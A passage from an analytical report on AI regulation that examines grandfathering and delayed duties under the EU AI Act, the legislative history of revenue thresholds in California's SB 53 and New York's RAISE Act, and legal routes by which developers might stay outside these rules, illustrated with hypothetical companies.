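Little direct evidence shows how often companies push these costs onto a weaker partner. Orrick and DLA Piper advise on what contracts should contain, which doesn't show what companies sign. Colorado's ban suggests legislators considered one-sided clauses a risk, though it doesn't prove that such clauses were common. The case for statutory rights to information is stronger, because it rests only on Brook's lack of leverage over Alder.

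## Existing products and regulated industries: delayed and grandfathered duties

If Brook starts selling its triage tool in Europe before the high-risk duties begin, Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts both Brook and Carrow from most of those duties as long as the design stays the same. The July 2026 amendments enlarged this exemption and moved most of the rules on AI in machinery to a different law.

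### What Article 111 gives existing products

The current and earlier wordings appear side by side in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The article treats each kind of product differently:

| Product | On the EU market before | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark its output by 2 December 2026 |
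| Component of certain large EU databases, such as the visa system | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| System for a listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | No high-risk duties until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Whichever of the two dates above applies | Must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |

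The Act's bans apply to old and new products alike.

For general-purpose models, the article only postpones the duties. If Alder released Alder Mini in June 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary of the training content, but if it released the model in September 2025, the duty applied immediately. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified model gets the same extra time if both it and the original came out before August 2025. The case is harder when another company heavily retrains an old model in 2026. That company may have duties for its changes at once, while the original provider can still wait until August 2027 to supply its own documentation.

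The extra time for content marking ended on 2 December 2026. Before the amendments, Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* pointed out that Article 111 did not mention chatbots and content generators, which left it unclear whether older ones had any transparency duties. The amendments settle this for marking, but they leave open whether a chatbot launched in 2025 must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Cooley describes that duty as applying to systems launched from August 2026. The extra time suggests a wider reading, because older generators wouldn't have needed it if the Act's transparency rules never covered older products.

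High-risk systems for private customers have no final compliance deadline. Hogan Lovells contrasts this with ordinary product safety law, which usually sets a date after which non-compliant products can't stay on the market. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption as providing legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users. It excludes public authorities from the exemption "in light of public accountability", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111* shows. The original Act already included the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

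The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. If Carrow is a private hospital, it doesn't have to assign trained staff to oversee the old tool, keep its logs or tell patients about it. Brook is exempt too, so nobody has these duties under the Act. Device law may still cover the triage tool, but an old hiring tool has no comparable regulator, so rejected applicants must rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

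### How each delay exempts more products

Industry and some member states had asked for more time, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Council adopted on 29 June, postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12.

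The regulation's preamble also explains that the exemption applies to each "type and model" of system. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards.

Suppose Brook sells its first copy to a private hospital on 1 March 2027 and another 400 copies between 2028 and 2032. All 401 copies would have had to comply under the original dates, but none have to under the new ones. If Brook instead makes its first sale on 2 December 2027, the day the duties begin, every copy must comply. If companies launch ten new high-risk products a month for listed uses, the 16-month delay exempts 160 more designs, and their makers can sell any number of copies of each.

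Legislators could have postponed the duties without exempting more products. The original Article 111 exempted systems sold before 2 August 2026. If that date had stayed, Brook's tool would have been free of the duties only until December 2027. The amendments replaced the fixed date with the date on which the high-risk duties begin. For regulated products, the amendments therefore delayed the duties by one year but moved the cut-off for the exemption by two, from August 2026 to August 2028.

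European data protection authorities warned legislators that a delay would leave more high-risk systems out of scope, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the timetable gave companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially the riskiest systems, which have the most duties. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory predicted a race to market. Neither Lagodinsky nor Vranken named a company that had rushed out a product.

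The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the changes as making innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", according to The Stack's *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road*. Her claim is largely true for products launched after the new dates, but the delay lets more products avoid the requirements altogether.

### Keeping a product unchanged

According to the Act's preamble, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a change counts as one depends on what the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment. An exempt product may never have had such an assessment under the Act, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. CERRE identifies the same problem for general-purpose systems.

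SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off and control changes carefully afterwards. This is sensible advice, since the documentation can later serve as the missing baseline for judging changes, but it also shows how a company can stay exempt by limiting changes to its product.

CERRE illustrates how hard it is to tell which changes count. A retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, then feeds it staff attendance records, uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis. Those changes together are probably substantial. It is less clear whether any of these would be:

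- using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, when the assessment covered only entry-level jobs
- retraining it on the last twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings
- replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version

The last of these could affect patients. Suppose Alder releases a better model in 2029 that would raise the accuracy of Brook's tool from 88% to 92%. If switching models counts as a significant change, Brook would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, so it may keep the old model. At a hospital with 20,000 emergency patients a year, keeping it would mean about 800 more wrong rankings a year.

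Customers may leave Brook for a better product, which limits this incentive. Hogan Lovells acknowledges that competition could remove old systems, but notes that many serve a specific purpose and may never need a significant redesign. A tool that scores CVs against a fixed list could stay on sale for years, while a product built on fast-changing language models would look outdated much sooner.

An unchanged product can also become less reliable when something it depends on changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's ward alarm sets its sensitivity from a risk score that a different company's system produces before surgery. When that company recalibrates the score, the alarm may start to miss patients. If the alarm is exempt under Article 111, it would probably stay exempt, because its own design has not changed.

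The rule for public authorities could also divide the market. From August 2030, Brook could sell a compliant version to public hospitals and the old version to private hospitals.

### Safety components and machinery

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The amendments narrowed both conditions.

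A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes is not a safety component. In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that sends cars to busy floors is not.

A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its intended purpose. A lift company therefore couldn't exclude its door sensor by describing it as a convenience, even though the provider determines the intended purpose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that only the AI Act's definition matters under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the company couldn't rely on a different definition in lift law either. The new definition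 therefore probably removes few dangerous components from the Act.

The change to the other condition could matter more. A product no longer meets it if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Suppose a wireless smoke alarm uses AI to detect fires and needs an outside assessment only for its radio. Its AI would not be classed as high-risk under this route, even though a failure could kill someone. Radio equipment law still requires the alarm to be safe, but has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data.

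For machinery, such as a factory robot that uses a camera to stop when a worker comes near, the amendments leave only a few of the AI Act's provisions directly in force. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, takes over. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's duties for regulated products begin.

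Most of the robot maker's duties should therefore pass to another law with similar content. The match is weaker for fundamental rights, because the regulation calls for "health and safety requirements". The list also omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, so the factory may have to find its own responsibilities in workplace safety law. If the robot also scores workers' productivity, the AI Act still covers that function as a listed high-risk use in employment.

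The transfer depends on the Commission meeting its deadline. Michael McNamara, the Parliament's lead negotiator, warned Soares that moving AI rules into sector laws could delay standards and prove deregulatory. The amendments reduce this risk by letting manufacturers use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. If the new requirements are late, the robot maker will still be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, which require an outside assessment for some self-learning safety components.

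Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She argued that if AI rules moved to toy law, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until that law had AI-specific rules. The final amendments moved only machinery, so toys stay under the AI Act.

### When another regulator's rules count as compliance

For toys, lifts, medical devices and other regulated products, the Commission can remove particular AI Act duties only if sector law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. It must adopt the rules that specify these cases by 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the year as 2028. The Commission can't use this power to remove deployers' duties.

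Laws that exempt supervised companies, or treat them as compliant, do not always make that check. These examples range from a strict condition to almost none:

| Law | Company | Condition | Does the other rule cover the same risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's 2024 act, now replaced | Banks | Their regulator's AI rules are at least as strict and require audits for discrimination | Yes |
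| Colorado's 2026 act | Insurers | They follow the state's rules on insurers' algorithms | Mostly, since those rules address unfair discrimination |
| EU AI Act | Banks | They follow EU rules on banks' internal governance | Partly, and only for some duties, such as most of quality management |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) | Federally insured banks | They comply with banking law | Only where banking law addresses discrimination |
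| Colorado's 2026 act | Hospitals | HIPAA covers them | No, since HIPAA protects health records |

The Texas clause lifts only that law's narrow ban on using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and lending law already prohibits much of the same conduct. Colorado's hospital exemption leaves a larger gap. Regulators can penalise Carrow under HIPAA for leaking a patient's records, but HIPAA has no rules on whether a triage tool ranks patients correctly. Medical device law may cover that, but the exemption applies whether or not it does.

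### Do these rules favour established companies?

Critics of grandfathering say it gives established companies an advantage. Supporters of the US frontier laws say those laws burden only the largest companies. Both claims can be true because they concern different laws.

Hogan Lovells asks whether the EU exemption creates an "unfair market advantage". Suppose compliance costs €600,000 over five years, and a new company called Finch enters the triage market in 2028 with 20 customers. Finch would have to recover €30,000 from each. Brook's tool is exempt, so Brook can charge less. Finch can advertise that its product meets the Act's requirements, but a hospital choosing mainly on price may not care.

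The exemption covers products on the market before the deadline, whatever the company's size. Brook, which has fifteen employees, benefits from it, while a multinational that launches its first triage tool in 2028 has to comply. Large companies still gain more overall if they have more of these products.

The frontier laws place their most expensive duties on the largest companies, but compliance costs can still protect those companies from competitors. If a framework, risk assessments and an audit cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. The biggest developers also had safety policies before the laws required them, so a company that has just crossed the threshold may have more new work to do.

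This protection is probably weak at the frontier. The chip time for a frontier training run costs about $140 million, which keeps out far more companies than a $5 million compliance programme would. The revenue threshold also spares new companies the main costs while they grow.

The argument is stronger for the EU's high-risk rules, where a start-up can build a product cheaply and compliance may be one of its largest expenses. Simplified paperwork for small and mid-sized companies lowers that cost, but Finch still has to do safety work that Brook can skip. There is no market evidence yet on the size of this advantage, because the high-risk duties haven't begun. A final deadline for products sold to private customers, like the one for public authorities, would limit how long the advantage could last.

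## The legislative record: who asked for the exemptions

The best-documented request for California's revenue test came from Anthropic, a company far too large to benefit from it. Requests for other exemptions are harder to trace. Successive versions of a bill show when legislators added or removed a clause, and letters show what a company or trade group wanted. But legislators agreed on several of the most important changes in private, and nobody has taken credit for them.

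### SB 1047 and its thresholds

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing on the bill's successor, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have required developers to assess a model before release and hire an outside auditor, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

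If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For Alder's $280 million training run, that comes to $28 million or $84 million. California's current law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000. The checks would have given the state a second source of information about who was training large models. SB 53 left these companies out and did not assign the checks to anyone else.

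At first the bill defined a covered model by compute alone, at 10^26 operations. Wiener then added the condition that training must cost at least $100 million. Few exemptions have as clear a record of who added them and why. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* quotes him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups."

Companies that modified a covered model had a separate threshold. In the text that ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result was a "derivative". The California Legislature's *SB 1047* applied its limits on use and release to both derivatives and originals. Brook's retraining took one ten-thousandth of the threshold compute, so Alder would have kept duties for Brook's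 version.

### Changes for open-source developers

Critics said such duties would harm open-source development, since a publisher of weights can't control what others do with them. Wiener answered that the shutdown requirement covered only models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. He promised amendments to clarify both points.

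One version of the bill also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quoted this clause and called the changes a big improvement. But he strongly disagreed that any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility, because users can easily undo an open model's safeguards. A similar information duty would help companies that now face the EU's one-third test without knowing the original model's training compute.

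An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, had only the compute threshold for fine-tuning, and the $10 million condition was added later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the cost condition was meant to further protect the open-source ecosystem and that no government agency could change it. The same amendments counted only the fine-tuning a company did itself, not earlier modifications by others.

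At the chip prices used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have exempted almost nobody at the start. It would have protected developers spending less than $10 million if a new state board had lowered the compute threshold, which the board could have done from 2027. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that this board would have had nine members, including at least one from the open-source community.

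These concessions didn't end the opposition. According to CoinGeek, Anthropic had sent Wiener a long list of suggestions and objected in particular to lawsuits before any harm had occurred and to a new Frontier Model Division. The final bill had no such division. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. OpenAI wanted more than an exemption, and argued in a letter that Fortune (2024) described that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition.

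### The veto and the advice that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

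Taken literally, the first objection is an argument for covering more developers. But *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They considered thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also objected that a size test can catch an established company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI, like the furniture seller that made Alder a large developer in the earlier example. The group would have used compute mainly as an easy first filter to find companies that deserved a closer look.

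Both the veto message and the experts' report therefore gave Wiener reasons against exempting developers based on their size, but SB 53 still ended up with a revenue test.

### How SB 53 got its revenue test

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. It covered every developer above 10^26 operations, a threshold that its findings said captured only "highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

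The day before, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had proposed limiting such rules to the largest developers. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual research and development or capital spending of around $1 billion. The company invited start-ups to suggest others. The same committee's July analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), cited this proposal and recorded that Wiener had agreed to add a $100 million revenue test. The stated purpose was to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups".

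The documents trace a company's suggestion into a bill. The purpose of the revenue test is also open to question. If the bill's findings were right, the compute threshold had already excluded ordinary start-ups, so the revenue test could help only companies like Alder, which spend hundreds of millions on training before they have much to sell.

The July amendments would also have required large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee presented both changes as improvements, and its analysis does not describe either as a concession made in exchange for the other.

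By 5 September the bill had changed again:

| | 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | 5 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue above which a frontier developer has the full duties | Any | $100 million | $500 million |
| Duties of a frontier developer below that line | No line | None | Short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Independent audit | No | Yearly from 2030 | No |
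| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The final law's higher revenue threshold favoured mid-sized developers such as Alder, but the law demands more of the smallest frontier developers than the July amendments did. With $200 million in revenue, Alder would have had every duty under the amendments, including the audit, but has only the lighter ones under the final law. A lab with $50 million, which would have had no duties in July, now has to publish a short report and notify the state of critical incidents.

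Some of the September changes helped developers of every size. One removed the duty to report a theft of model weights if it hurt nobody. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. The legislature also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, so those rules don't protect outside testers who find a danger.

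### Who wanted the September changes

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but didn't match each change to a request. The San Francisco Public Press tried to. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener couldn't recall many details, and his staff told the newspaper they couldn't say who was behind individual edits.

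One change does match a written request. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine who the law covered, calling it "unfettered or unchecked authority". The September text removed that power. The power had always been limited, because the Attorney General could not add poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new statute.

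The increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million has no such explanation. Anthropic had suggested a figure around $100 million, and the trade groups didn't want a revenue test at all. The increase made the law worse by the standard they set in September, when the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted the governor's experts in support.

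It is also unclear who had the audit requirement removed. Commenters on the experts' draft report had complained that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and the committee responded with the 2030 start date.

The trade groups also failed to get several things they asked for, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and a statement in the law that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. Without that statement, it is unclear how far Alder's duties extend to a version of its model that Brook has retrained.

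Letters do not always match what a bill contained at the time. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the final vote, quotes the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objecting to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". By then the bill's dollar threshold was $500 million in revenue.

### Where companies, investors and safety groups stood

These are the positions on SB 53 for which there is a public record:

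| Party | Position | Does the law bind it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Support, including for the exemption of smaller companies | Yes |
| OpenAI | Asked that following federal or international frameworks count as compliance | Yes |
| Meta | Opposed | Yes |
| Google | No public position | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed unless amended | Only through members that are frontier developers |
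| Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | No |
| University of California | Support | Only if it trains a model above the threshold |

GovTech counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, because the state can accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, but not for the rest of the law.

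Anthropic is the clearest case of a company backing a rule that also bound it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It said that it and other leading labs already followed most of the practices in the bill, and that without a law they might feel pressure to cut back on safety work to compete. By its own account, the law would require Anthropic to change little and would stop competitors from doing less.

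The revenue test doesn't fit well with the common suspicion that big labs support regulation to burden smaller rivals, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt those rivals. Anthropic may have wanted to make the bill easier to pass, or believed that small developers posed less risk. It conceded that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models.

Anthropic's later proposals would exempt fewer well-funded labs. In June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), the company called for mandatory testing of models above 10^25 operations if the developer had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a lab with rich investors and few sales, which a revenue test would miss. It might also cover some of Anthropic's newest competitors, but that doesn't prove the company proposed it for this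 reason. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, defended the $500 million revenue threshold in an interview with WIRED, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED pointed out that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could.

The trade groups' motives are just as uncertain. They may have been worried about dangerous models from small companies, as they wrote. They may also have wanted their members' rivals to share the burden, or expected a bill that covered start-ups to attract more opponents. Their objection to the Attorney General's power to revise the definition fits poorly with the first explanation, because revising it would be the quickest way to reach a dangerous small developer. However, the groups also complained that the July text barred the Attorney General from doing so.

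Safety groups accepted the exemption and used it to promote the bill. The Secure AI Project and its allies told senators that SB 53 would "impose no burden on smaller companies". The University of California supported the bill even though it doesn't exempt universities, possibly because it would place CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, at the university if feasible.

Less of the text can be traced to investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* cites a New York Times report that the firm and Meta had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums. Pledges that large may make legislators cautious, but they can't be tied to a particular clause.

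### New York's change from spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with a coverage test based on spending. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a model counted as a frontier model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

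It also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model and which are usually smaller. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. CSIS infers that legislators probably had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, and the numbers fit, since that January 2025 model had a reported cost of about $6 million. But a company that had spent only $6 million would have been far below the $100 million total, so in practice the clause applied to cheaper models from companies above that total.

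Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. They also removed the distillation clause and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments kept the university exemption, which was already in the 2025 text.

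Suppose Alder spends $280 million on its large model and another $8 million distilling it into a small one. Under the 2025 text, Alder would have been a large developer and both models would have been frontier models. Now Alder has only the lighter duties, because its revenue is $200 million, and no duties apply to the small model, because $8 million buys far fewer than 10^26 operations. Investor-funded labs like Alder are the main group to which the full duties no longer apply.

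Rich companies with cheap computing are now covered. If chip time costs $1.40 an hour instead of $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $98 million. At that price, a software company with $10 billion in revenue could have trained a model slightly above the compute threshold without being covered by the 2025 text. It would now be a large frontier developer, subject to every duty. More such companies will be covered as computing gets cheaper, whereas the old spending test would have exempted more companies each year.

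New York's public record of requests is thinner than California's. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) says that the association submitted several comments and asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA argued that the bill would expose publishers of open models to lawsuits over uses they did not intend and could not oversee. It also repeated that both states ignored smaller developers, a complaint that the new revenue test did not address.

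New York may simply have dropped the distillation clause because it was copying California, as Cooley says of most of the changes. CSIS suggests instead that legislators realised other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, but that would have been a reason to widen the clause rather than delete it. Illinois then used the same revenue threshold, so who has the full duties in three states now depends on a figure of $500 million that no one in California has explained.

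### Lobbying over the EU exemptions

The best-known request in Europe came from President Emmanuel Macron of France. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that he openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source providers such as the French company Mistral. Large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI, also tried to influence the law. According to CSIS, member states were reluctant from the start to place duties on the most advanced developers.

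Open-source providers got part of what they wanted, but their exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so how much it helps them depends on where systemic risk begins. Chun and colleagues describe the threshold of 10^25 operations as a reported compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, the figures that the European Parliament and the Commission were arguing over.

If the threshold had been 10^24 operations, Alder Mini, which took 4 × 10^24, would have been presumed to pose systemic risk and lost the open-source exemption. At 10^26, about fifteen of the models in the May 2026 count would have avoided the strictest duties. The threshold probably mattered more to companies like Mistral than the wording of the exemption did.

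The requests behind the 2026 amendments were mainly for more time, because technical standards were late. The delay in standards was a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but not to exempt more existing products or move machinery to a separate law.

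## Legal and technical analyses of how developers could stay outside the rules

Researchers looking for gaps in AI laws have found that a developer could avoid duties by changing who owns the lab, who sells the model, how it trains the model or how it describes the product. Their analyses do not show whether companies have done this.

### Avoidance under the EU AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian catalogue tactics for "avoision" of the EU AI Act, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a tactic only if it complies with the letter of the Act, works against its intent and saves the company something. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so a company has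 good reason to prefer a lawful tactic to ignoring the rules.

The authors sort the tactics into three tiers: escaping the Act's scope, fitting into an exemption, and moving into a category with lighter duties.

A company could try to stay outside the Act by placing a person between its AI system and users in the Union. Brook could run its triage tool outside the Union and send each ranking to a nurse there, who would phone Carrow with a decision. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, and Brook would argue that Carrow used only the nurse's decision. That argument is weak because the Act's preamble extends the law to output intended for use in the Union, specifically to prevent circumvention. People also tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the nurse might approve whatever the tool recommended, which would leave patients no safer.

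A developer could qualify for the open-source exemption by publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run. The developer would avoid the documentation duties while giving other companies little they could use. This tactic has limited scope because the exemption doesn't cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the models that cost the most to run are often above that threshold. Colonna's concern about research contracts belongs in the same tier.

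In the last tier, a company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a less strictly regulated category. For example, the Act treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, so a company with a product for schools could present it as a general-purpose model with teaching as one of many uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, this would probably fail if the company's own advertising promoted the high-risk use.

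The paper acknowledges that there is "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act. Most of the duties had yet to begin when it was written in 2025, so it often relies on examples from other fields. When the EU started regulating genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the rules didn't cover. These examples are a good reason to expect some avoidance, but they don't indicate how much.

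### Companies that classify themselves

Many of these tactics work only because the company makes the first judgement about its own product. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter criticised this in a 2024 article on the Act's loopholes, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites. One rule she criticised was an exception in Article 6, which lets the provider of a system for a listed high-risk use conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document this assessment, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before the product goes on sale.

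Suppose a company sells software that prepares job applications for a recruiter. If the software only removes duplicates, exempting it makes sense because the full high-risk duties would waste money. If it also sets aside applications it classifies as incomplete, it may determine who gets an interview. The company could still describe the task as procedural, and the rejected applicants would have little chance of finding out.

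Brook would find the filter harder to use because it never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking patients from their personal health data probably counts as profiling.

Providers that abuse the filter risk a fine if a national authority finds that they misclassified a system to get round the requirements. But an authority has to notice the product first, which is why Wachter and other scholars would prefer independent assessments. According to the Act's preamble, these should eventually become more common but remain limited for now, because the organisations that would carry them out have little experience with AI.

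### Restructuring a company to stay below the revenue threshold

Corporate structure matters most under the three US state laws, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models don't depend on revenue. Consider Garnet, a software company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and three arrangements that might keep a powerful model free of the full duties:

| Arrangement | Affiliate test | Prior-year revenue test | Definition of developer |
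| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garnet spins off its AI lab, Hollis | Met only while Garnet controls Hollis or someone controls both | Eventually counts only Hollis's own revenue | Includes Hollis once it starts a large enough training run |
| Garnet buys 30% of Alder and supplies its computing power | Uncertain, because the acts don't define "control" | Leaves out money from investors | Includes Alder |
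| Alder trains a model and Garnet sells it | Not met, since the companies are unrelated | Irrelevant to Garnet unless it is a developer | Includes Alder, but probably not Garnet |

In the first arrangement, Garnet sets up Hollis as a subsidiary in 2026. Hollis becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a frontier training run, because it has a rich parent. In June 2027, Garnet gives its Hollis shares to its own shareholders. The two companies are still affiliates if one founder has a majority of the votes in both. If the shareholders are thousands of funds and individuals, probably nobody controls both companies, and they are no longer affiliates.

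It is less clear when Hollis would stop being large. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts the previous year's revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates" but doesn't specify the date for identifying the affiliates. Hollis could argue that it has had no affiliates since June 2027, so only its own revenue counts. The state could reply that Garnet was an affiliate during 2026 and for half of 2027, which would keep Hollis large through 2027 and arguably through 2028. After that, Hollis would be large only if its own revenue were high enough.

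The spin-off also affects models that Garnet trained before it created Hollis. California's definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so Garnet stays a frontier developer after giving the model away. Hollis received a finished model, so it becomes a developer only when it starts a large training run of its own. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so Garnet could argue that it stopped being a developer when it gave up the lab. If that argument is correct, a model could be in use in Illinois while no developer owes duties for it.

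New York and Illinois are better equipped than California to address this kind of split, because both define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert" and California's act does not. If Garnet and Hollis continued to plan and fund their work together, either state could try to treat them as one developer with $10 billion in revenue.

Both states also require large frontier developers to file an ownership statement. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands, which could alert the state to a transfer from Garnet to Hollis. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. But a company that considers itself too small to be a large developer doesn't file a statement, so the state gets no ownership list in the cases where it would be most useful.

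In the second arrangement, whether Garnet is Alder's affiliate depends on how "control" is defined. Under US banking law, a company that holds at least 25% of a class of another's voting shares controls it, so Garnet's 30% would make it an affiliate. US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. By that standard, a right to veto Alder's budget would matter more than the size of the stake. A right to stop supplying computing power is harder to classify, because it wouldn't let Garnet choose Alder's managers, but Alder might be unable to train its next model without Garnet's consent.

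The form of Garnet's payment also matters. Alder has $200 million in revenue. If Garnet spends $350 million on access to Alder's models, Alder's revenue rises to $550 million and it becomes a large developer the following January. If Garnet spends that money on new shares instead, Alder's revenue stays at $200 million, even though either payment could fund the same training run. Companies have many commercial reasons to choose one over the other, so a lab financed by a minority investor isn't necessarily avoiding the rules. The second arrangement is the hardest to address because it is an ordinary way to finance a lab and the statutes give the state little basis for challenging it.

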